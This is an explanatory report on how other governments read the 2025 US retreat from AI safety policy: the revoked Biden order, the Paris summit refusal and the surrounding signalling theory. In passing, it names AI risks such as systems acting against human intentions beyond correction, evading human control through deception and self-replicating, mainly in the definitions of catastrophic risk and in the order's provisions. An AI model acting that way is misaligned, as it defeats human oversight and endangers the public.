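# International Reception of the 2025 US Retreat from AI Safety Policy

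## American AI safety commitments before 2025 and how other governments could read them

In 2025 the United States government withdrew or downgraded much of its policy on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It revoked its main executive order on the subject, refused to sign the statement of an international AI summit in Paris, took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Institute and opposed proposals to govern AI globally. Several other governments had been working with American officials to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, while China had only begun to discuss the dangers with Washington. All of them had reason to ask how much weight the American government actually gave to catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass harm, either because people misuse it (to make a biological weapon, for example) or because AI systems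 act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Below, "concern" means that weight, which can differ from what officials say and from their readiness to work with others.

### What the United States had joined and built by January 2025

Much of the American record dates from a single week in the autumn of 2023. On 1 and 2 November, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States joined 27 other countries, including China, and the European Union in a declaration on AI safety. In the UK Government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. Their commitments were weaker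 than these warnings. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies based on it, but accepted that approaches might differ with national circumstances and that regulation should be proportionate and "pro-innovation". The text did not oblige them to test any model or hold one back.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed joint testing of AI models by governments and AI companies. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members, which included the United States and its allies but not China.

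That same week, the US Department of Commerce announced the American AI Safety Institute (AISI) in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Its staff were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, provide environments for researchers to evaluate emerging risks, and work with similar bodies in allied countries, starting with Britain's. The department gave the institute no power to stop a company from releasing a model. It also tied the institute's work to the executive order that President Biden had signed a few days earlier.

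The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, carried this forward with fewer countries. Ministers from 27 nations and the EU signed a statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. China did not sign, although *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the separate pledges for companies. At the summit, Gina Raimondo, then the US Secretary of Commerce, launched an international network of AI safety institutes, and the United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The network's mission statement, published by the Canadian ministry ISED as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's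 *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* mentions more than $11 million in announcements ahead of the meeting. China was again absent, as Silicon UK pointed out in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024).

Washington had a more limited relationship with Beijing on AI. Biden and President Xi Jinping did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The two governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the United Nations. On 16 November 2024 in Lima, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President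 Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before and called it a step forward on AI safety and risk (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The two sides had planned further talks after Geneva, but none took place for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published by AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy.

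Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Their examples are the Seoul ministerial statement for coordination and a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes for collaboration. By January 2025 America's allies had done some of both with the United States, while China had only coordinated with it. Chinese officials therefore had to judge American concern mostly from words. British officials could also judge it from how their American counterparts behaved when the two institutes tested a model together.

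### Why American concern matters abroad

A government that slows its own AI developers, or makes them spend money on safety, risks being overtaken by a rival that does neither. Whether it is willing to take that risk depends partly on what it expects the rival to do. International relations scholars call this problem a stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable in which hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and chase a hare if the others seem likely to leave first.

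A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows where an estimate of the rival comes in. Let a government value the outcome at 1 if both it and its rival hold back, at 0 if neither does, at −*k* if it holds back alone, and at *e* if it presses ahead while the rival holds back. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Holding back is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* and pressing ahead is worth *pe*, so restraint is the better choice only if

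*p* > *k* / (1 + *k* − *e*).

With *k* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the government needs to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If its officials come to believe that the rival sees no danger, and so has no reason for restraint, *p* may fall below that threshold, and they will press ahead even though they would have preferred that both sides hold back. If they instead think an unrestrained AI programme could end in disaster even if they alone ran it, so that *e* is −0.5, the required confidence drops to 40%. A government that thinks the technology is more dangerous therefore needs less confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back.

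In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) focus on the danger that rivals attack the United States to prevent it from gaining an overwhelming lead in AI. They add that rivals who feel threatened might instead develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep pace.

The stag hunt fits China better than it fits Kenya or even France, because most governments have no frontier programme to restrain. They care about American concern because their people will use models built by the leading American companies, and because American officials are well placed to get those models tested. Governments may also draw opposite conclusions if the government closest to the leading developers stops worrying. One foreign ministry might take this as evidence that the risk is smaller than it had thought, while another might conclude that nobody is managing the risk.

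### Signals and costly signals

A signal is any act or statement from which others infer a government's beliefs or intentions. Some signals are easy to fake. In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Jervis drew the basic distinction between signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" and what Jervis called indices, which are behaviour too costly, or too much a part of the actor's make-up, to fake. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals, as Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000).

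A costly signal is one that a government would lose too much by sending if it lacked the belief or intention being signaled. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) makes explicit that the signal does not have to hurt an honest sender. For example, anyone selling a used car can say that the engine is sound. An offer to pay for a year's repairs is more informative, because the owner of a good car expects a bill of perhaps $100 and the owner of a bad one expects $3,000. The buyer can infer that the owner of a bad car would probably not have made the offer.

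For AI, a comparable act would be a law that lets a public institute delay the release of a domestic company's model until the model passes tests of whether it can help people develop biological weapons. A government that thought the danger imaginary would see no benefit from such a law, only a delay of several months that helps foreign competitors. It could give a speech about biological weapons without that disadvantage.

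There are several ways to pay. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated tying hands, where leaders commit themselves publicly and suffer at home if they back down, from sinking costs, where they spend money up front, for instance by mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which fall due later, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can recover over time. In Quek's experiments all four made a sender more credible when the costs were high, and only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the scheme to AI. Its examples of hand-tying are policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. Licensing rules and test facilities are sunk costs, long-term verification of AI systems is an installment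 cost, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible one. (CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender pays a price for backing down. That describes hand-tying well but fits sunk costs badly, since the sender has spent the money whether it backs down or not.)

Measured this way, the American record was fairly weak evidence of concern. The Bletchley Declaration placed few constraints on the United States, because the participants had promised so little that a later government could ignore the text without clearly breaking it. A government with no concern might have joined to please its British hosts. The AISI was better evidence, because it took staff, money and official attention and kept working between summits. Even so, it had no power over releases, so it did not force Washington to choose between safety and its companies' lead. Sullivan said the nuclear statement did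 not arise from worry that either country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called it "a good place to start". The two presidents had renounced something that neither was about to do, which is useful as an opening but is little evidence of what either would give up.

Washington did send one costly signal about AI in these years by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, at American chipmakers' expense. Siddiqui and colleagues count four expansions of those controls under Biden. But while an American official could describe the controls as a precaution against dangerous military uses, a Chinese official could see them as an attempt to hold China down, with no bearing on whether Americans feared AI itself. Yoder treats this kind of ambiguity as a general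 obstacle to reassurance, because the receiver often cannot tell which issue drove the sender's behaviour, and a sender with bad intentions will encourage the more favourable interpretation.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a formal model to show that states can reassure one another, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory tests that strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts. Yoder thinks that earlier models made reassurance look easier than it is. Cooperative gestures often leave even an honest state more exposed, so honest states hesitate, which makes them hard to tell from dishonest ones. A rising state has a further problem, because its good behaviour while others can still constrain it is weak evidence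 of how it will behave once they cannot.

This literature is about whether one state means harm to another. Concern about AI is instead a belief about a technology, which is somewhat easier for outsiders to judge. A government that expects a disaster has a selfish reason to guard against it at home, whatever its rivals do, so its domestic precautions may reveal more than its diplomacy. Western governments have read domestic policy this way before. They came to trust Soviet foreign policy more after Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents and loosened emigration rules between 1985 and 1987. Foreign officials therefore had good reason to watch what Washington did with its own executive order and institute, even though neither was addressed to them.

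### Concern, cooperation and the power to bind

An observer who says that the Americans "are not serious about AI safety" may mean at least three things: that the American government does not believe in the danger, that it believes in it but prefers to deal with it alone, or that it believes in it and wants to cooperate but cannot promise anything on behalf of the next president.

A government's concern about catastrophic AI risk does not reliably predict its willingness to cooperate with other governments. A very worried government can become less cooperative because it concludes that the safest course is to reach powerful AI before anyone less careful does. A government with little concern may sign whatever its allies propose. Refusing to sign a summit text is therefore direct evidence about a government's willingness to cooperate on those terms, but only indirect evidence about its concern.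 Observers who confuse the two will tend to overreact to diplomatic snubs, and may also have been too impressed by the signatures of 2023.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing commitment from signalling, which earlier scholars had often confused. A signal informs others about what a government is like now, while a commitment changes what it will be able or willing to do later. Patell and Guest describe the resulting difficulty as the type shift problem. Standard models of costly signalling assume that a state's underlying character stays fixed, but governments change their personnel and leaders change their minds, so a signal that would be credible from an unchanging state may not be credible from a real one. This difficulty was plainly visible in the American case, because the AISI's work rested heavily on an executive order, which a new president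 can revoke unilaterally. The San Francisco meeting and the Lima statement both came after the election of November 2024, when everyone present knew that the administration had about two months left.

A foreign government could therefore have reasonably believed that Biden's officials were sincerely concerned about AI safety, but that their concern was a poor guide to US policy in 2025. The retreat would have confirmed that government's existing doubts that American policy would last from one administration to the next. The only new thing it would have learned about American concern was what the new leadership believed.

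### What would count as evidence of a changed estimate

Foreign ministries have to infer how concerned the United States is about AI safety, and outsiders have to infer what those ministries believe. The most direct evidence is what officials and their advisers say, but they speak for a purpose. A Chinese diplomat gains by calling the United States irresponsible, whatever the diplomat thinks privately, and a British minister who needs American goodwill gains by saying nothing. Scholars and think-tank staff can speak more freely, but their opinions are not policy. AI Safety in China gives this warning about a collection of Chinese expert views from May 2026, while adding that such views help shape the domestic debate. Published policy documents are steadier evidence than speeches. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 American and Chinese documents, from governments and companies, and found at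 least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Their study describes what the two sides wrote about AI, but not what each believed about the other.

Changed behaviour is harder to fake, since it takes money and diplomatic effort. A government that starts its own testing programme, loosens its own rules or looks for new partners soon after an American act may be reacting to it, but that inference can easily be wrong. Governments had their own industrial and electoral reasons for all of these steps in 2025, and plans announced after the retreat may well have been in preparation before it. Behaviour can also stay the same while beliefs change, since an ally that depends on American technology may have no alternative.

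Surveys could track the same question over time, but they usually reach the public, or experts who agree to answer, and seldom the officials who make the decisions. A broad question, such as whether respondents "trust the United States on AI", would also combine opinions about concern, cooperation, reliability and probably the president at the time into one number.

The remaining sources are reports by journalists, former officials, and analysts who talk to people in government. They sometimes have access that nobody else has, but they also sometimes exaggerate. For example, Bucknall and colleagues write that in the Lima statement the two presidents also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. The sentence on nuclear weapons in the White House readout covers only the decision to use them. A reader who knew the agreement only from the later account would think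 that Washington and Beijing had given up much more than they had.

Even a complete record of signals would not show how leaders interpreted them. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American leaders under Carter and Reagan judged Soviet intentions, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's. Leaders often overlooked costly signals. They gave more weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, and interpreted evidence through their existing beliefs, so those who began with a hostile view tended to explain away conciliatory acts. Intelligence agencies focused chiefly on weapons. If the pattern holds for AI, a blunt speech heard in person may have influenced a foreign leader more than any change in a testing institute's budget or mandate, and the opinion of a leader who already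 distrusted Washington may not have fallen much further.

A proper measurement would require asking the same foreign officials the same questions about American concern before and after 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues did not do this, since they collected their documents in April 2024, and there is no earlier round from the same people to compare with the Chinese views from May 2026. It is unclear whether anyone else has done it. Foreign ministries and intelligence services presumably wrote their own assessments in both years, but governments tend to keep these closed for decades. Yarhi-Milo could use such material only because the Cold War was over.

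## The revocation of the Biden executive order in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained Biden's main instructions to federal agencies on AI safety, within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025. Observers disagreed from the first day about how much this changed. Some pointed out that agencies had already done nearly everything Biden had asked of them, while others reported that important safety requirements had ended immediately. Both were largely right, because the order combined tasks that agencies could finish with duties that had no end date.

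### What the order did about catastrophic risk

Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provisions on catastrophic risk applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

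Companies developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and how it had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The order did not let officials delay a release.

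The Department of Commerce was to decide which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ for models it treats as a systemic risk, according to RANE, a risk-intelligence firm. That is a tenth of the general American threshold, and the Act requires developers of such models to test them and reduce the risks as well as report.

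Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Commerce Department set out the reasoning in a proposed rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. The government also had to prepare for hostile states or terrorists who might use them to develop weapons. Most of this argument is about military supply, and only the last part is about catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes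 Next?* reports that some Republicans in Congress thought this was a flawed use of the Act.

Commerce first sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, major developers and computing providers had responded by that September, when Commerce proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports. Companies would report any relevant work, including work planned for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

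The order also addressed biological risk separately. It told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend how to oversee models that posed this risk. The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The most practical measure was screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who learns from an AI system how to build a pathogen still needs the genetic material, which commercial suppliers make to order. The White House science office was to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund biological research were to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

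Much of the rest of the order had little to do with catastrophe. Safety and security was one of its eight principles, and most of the others concerned matters such as workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. On government use, according to Fortune (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools were not harming the public. Because the order covered so many topics, people could easily disagree about what sort of order it was. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the order's approach "consumer-focused", although the order also had provisions on weapons and computing power.

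### The two orders of 20 and 23 January

Trump had promised the revocation at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. He said he would cancel the order "on Day One" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, as The Washington Times (2024) recalled. Republicans put the promise in their platform in July 2024. They wrote that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, according to Fortune (2024).

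Trump kept the promise in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revokes 78 presidential actions. The AI order is 59th on the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump justifies the whole list by attacking Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate. The text mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order. Trump also told his advisers to review what agencies had done under all 78 actions, and gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

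Three days later he signed an order about AI itself, Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This made it American policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", which Trump justified by its benefits for national security, the economy and "human flourishing". Senior advisers were to review immediately every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. If an agency could not do so at once, it had to grant all the exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an AI action plan. (The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* applies the 180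 days to the review, but Trump set that deadline only for the plan.)

Trump gave two reasons in the second order: AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and some existing policies were barriers to innovation. The only such policies he identified were the two OMB memoranda. The fact sheet that accompanied the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), adds that Biden's requirements for companies were "unnecessarily burdensome" and threatened the American lead. None of the three documents discusses whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon or might escape human control.

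### What lapsed, what was complete and what survived

Companies' duty to report to the government was in force until 20 January, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), and the IAPP wrote that they no longer had to submit their safety test results. It is hard to say how much information the government lost. Commerce had never finalised the rule on quarterly reports, and Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explained. The freeze also stopped a companion rule under which cloud companies would have reported foreign customers who trained large models on American hardware. The government had therefore built only a survey, not a permanent reporting system, and little is publicly known about how companies and officials exchanged information in practice. The Defense Production Act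 remained law, so Trump still had the power to collect the information after revoking Biden's instruction to do so.

Agencies had already completed most of the other tasks. They had created more than 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and councils, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025), which called the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move". The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the Biden administration had reported meeting its goals, except for a few deadlines in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the repeal alone had "little substantive impact".

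That conclusion is fair for the order as a whole but too generous for its provisions on catastrophic risk. Continuing duties were a small part of the order's text but much of what it did about those risks. A finished study of AI and biological weapons is still useful after a president revokes the order that commissioned it, but a survey of companies' training plans goes out of date as soon as they start on the next model, and by January 2025 the first survey was a year old. The requirement to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their customers also depended on agencies continuing to enforce it.

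Several related policies survived the revocation. The AISI remained, at least for the time being, because Commerce had created it under its own long-standing powers. Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also remained in force, even though he had issued it to fulfil a section of the revoked order. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked two other national security memoranda in March, but not this one. According to Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war*, the revocation also did not directly cancel NIST's voluntary guidance on synthetic content, though that guidance now faced a review. Companies could also keep their voluntary safety pledges. RANE noted that Amazon, Nvidia and several others had said after the election that their positions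 on safe AI were unchanged.

The rules on the government's own use of AI survived in revised form. OMB's new memoranda require agencies to provide human oversight and manage risks when they use "high-impact AI", in language that mirrors some Biden-era policies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems and report when they waive the safeguards. This outcome is slightly odd because Republicans had complained mostly about ideology, which has more to do with the civil rights and federal use provisions than with computing thresholds. Yet the administration wrote new rules for federal use, while the reporting duty on the most dangerous models lapsed without a replacement.

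### First readings abroad

Readers outside the United States learned about the revocation mainly from news agencies, which presented it as the removal of a safety policy. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried, described the old order as an attempt to reduce risks to consumers, workers and national security. *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025), from the French agency AFP, concluded that the United States, which had most of the world's most powerful models, now had no formal guidelines for developing them. It contrasted this with the EU's binding AI Act and China's developing rules. AFP's conclusion overstates the change, since NIST's guidance was still available and the same report described the old policy as "largely voluntary".

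Others were more interested in competition. Bloomberg's *Trump Pushes to Make US an AI Superpower, With Fewer Guardrails* (2025) summed up Trump's message to the industry as "Just build". PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* paired the repeal with a French minister's criticism of the EU AI Act. The minister may not have been responding to Trump, but the pairing suggests that Europeans could draw a different lesson from the repeal, that their own rules were now a handicap. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, told the IAPP that the revocation could embolden companies to resist working with safety institutes around the world and to press the EU to weaken its guidance on the AI Act. By 26 February RANE's analysts saw a growing consensus on both sides of the Atlantic that safety should come second to competitiveness. They also thought that Trump's policy largely continued Biden's,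 because Biden had regulated so little.

Foreign governments seem to have said very little officially about the revocation itself, although the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI at Davos the next day. Their silence does not show that they thought it unimportant, because they had known for a year that Trump intended to do this, and any foreign ministry that took him seriously would have adjusted its expectations when he won the election. Still, the revocation may have made less of an impression than what followed. When the German Marshall Fund later listed the American actions that led Europeans to perceive a full-scale retreat from AI safety, it began with the Paris summit in February and did not mention the revocation.

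### Whether the revocation showed indifference to catastrophe

Some Americans did interpret it that way. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Trump was less supportive on "concerns around safety more broadly with regards to advanced systems". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the repeal as a defeat for "AI doomers". But Nelson had helped to shape Biden's policy and Gourley was not speaking for Trump, so neither's comments are good evidence of what the new administration believed.

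Trump's revocation of the order is weak evidence of what he believes about AI. He had promised it in 2023, in a speech about censorship, and breaking the promise would have made him look weak to his supporters. A president who was privately worried about AI-designed pathogens would have had nearly the same reason to keep it. The order was one of 78 actions revoked together, and nothing in the list indicates that anyone weighed the order's provisions on catastrophic risk before including it. The list also included orders on pandemic testing and global health security, which bear on catastrophic risk, but Trump gave no reasons specific to those either. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told the IAPP that he did not imagine the administration would want advanced models to reach China or other hostile actors. That is a concern about one kind of misuse, though it implies nothing about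 the administration's views on loss of control.

The administration's stated reasons do less to justify the revocation. Objections to ideological bias explain why Trump would discard the provisions on civil rights, but not why he would discard a duty to report tests for biological weapons. The objection to burdens on companies does apply to that duty. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump, had warned that onerous regulation would hold America back while China advanced. But a quarterly report is a small burden for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. Even Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale and an admirer of the new administration, said there were parts of Biden's order that "we strongly agree with", and declined to say which parts were harmful.

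Trump could also choose which of Biden's policies to keep. He left in place Biden's January 2025 orders on data centres and cybersecurity, and said the data centre plan sounded like something he would like. He could have revoked Order 14110 to keep his promise, then restored its reporting duty in the order he signed three days later.

This omission is more informative than the revocation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a foreign official thinks the new administration is equally likely to be concerned about catastrophic risk or indifferent to it. An indifferent administration would keep the promise to revoke the order with 95% probability, and a concerned one with 80%. By Bayes' rule, the revocation raises the official's estimate of indifference only from 50% to 54%. Suppose also that, after revoking the order, an indifferent administration would fail to replace the reporting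 duty 90% of the time and a concerned one 45% of the time. When the official sees no replacement, the estimate rises to about 70%.

The second step depends on what other ways a concerned administration had to learn about dangerous models. If its officials expected the AISI to get the same information through voluntary agreements with companies, they had less need for a compulsory report, and the 45% should be higher. They could still have expected this in January, since neither of Trump's orders mentioned the institute.

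## The American refusal at the Paris AI summit in February 2025

Foreign governments had said little about the revocation of Biden's order. Three weeks after it, on 10 and 11 February 2025, many of their leaders gathered in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance presented the new administration's views on AI. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. The speech and the refusal are very different as evidence, though many observers treated them as a single act. Vance chose his own words, but France and India oversaw the closing statement, which contained almost nothing about catastrophic risk for the Americans to accept or reject.

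### How the hosts moved the summit away from safety

The British had kept the Bletchley summit to about 100 people representing 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, and replaced "safety" in the title with "action", by which it mostly meant adopting AI. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the larger guest list made agreement harder but helped France attract investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the format to the annual United Nations climate conferences.

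The agenda also widened. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to EU governments, lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India, the co-chair, wanted poorer countries to share in the technology. The two hosts also ran a seven-month working group on governance with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, mentions safety frameworks as one item in a survey that also covered technical standards, ethics and public policy.

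Anne Bouverot, who headed the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended, said in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants who wanted to present work on emerging security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to hire hotel rooms around the city. The organisers gave a back room to discussion of the first International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred contributors, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had published a week earlier. CSIS noted that companies that had written safety frameworks, as they had promised in Seoul, used the main stage to promote new products instead of presenting the frameworks.

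### What the Paris statement contained

The AI Action Summit statement set six non-binding priorities: widening access to AI; making it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; using AI in ways that benefit workers; making it sustainable "for people and the planet"; and strengthening international cooperation on governance. The practical results, also non-binding, were a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

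The statement addresses safety in one short paragraph near the end. In it, the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which the Bletchley participants had covered in some form.

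At the Seoul summit, governments had agreed to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit. Transformer pointed out that the Paris text does not address thresholds or include a plan for setting them later. Ali Knott, an AI researcher in New Zealand, noted that the signatories do not even refer to the International AI Safety Report (Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*).

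The published list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, which surprised some observers, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW. Eight of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes also signed, less than three months after the network first met in San Francisco. The other two members, Britain and the United States, had the most experience of testing frontier models.

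### Who came from Washington

Vance led the American delegation. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), published three days before the summit opened, reported that the delegation would include Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office but no technical staff from the AISI. Two anonymous sources close to the planning told Reuters that the administration had cancelled trips by Commerce and Homeland Security department officials, including the institute's representatives. Neither the institute nor the two departments had commented when the story appeared.

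If the report is right, the administration left at home the people whose work bore most directly on catastrophic risk. The AISI tested models, and Biden had told Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The cancelled trips are modest evidence that the new leadership gave this work a low priority. They may also have been cancelled because the official programme had little for a model tester to do, or because the three-week-old administration had not yet decided what the institute was for. But staff of other countries' institutes were busy at the roughly 100 side events, some of them about loss of control, and sending a few Americans would have cost almost nothing.

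### What Vance said

Vance spoke for about fifteen and a half minutes on 11 February. His best-known line came within the first minute, according to the full transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he was not there to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of ...", but about AI opportunity. This accurately described how the hosts had changed the event's focus, and Macron could have said much the same, although taken alone the line sounds like a repudiation of Bletchley.

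Vance then made four points. American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship. Finally, the administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", because AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". None of these points was about catastrophic risk. Vance offered no evidence for his confident forecast about workers, and leading AI developers were telling governments to expect much more disruption.

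Vance's criticism of Europe was mainly about laws governing online content and personal data. He attacked the Digital Services Act for making American companies police "so-called misinformation", and the General Data Protection Regulation for burdening small firms with legal costs. He cited reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said the United States "cannot and will not accept". He never named the EU's AI Act or its testing requirements for the most capable models. The speech therefore showed European officials that Washington would fight rules that cost its companies money, but gave them much less indication of whether it thought those tests were pointless.

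Vance returned to safety in a passage on energy, where he said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Later he warned that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. That is a fair question about any lobbyist, but it does not settle whether the danger is real, since a company can exploit a real hazard for its own advantage. The American blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, disputed the premise that dominant companies seek such regulation, writing that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had consistently opposed the relevant regulations in public and in private. Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, read the warning as an argument for fair competition, but doubted that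 the administration meant it because its competition officials were retreating from action against large technology companies.

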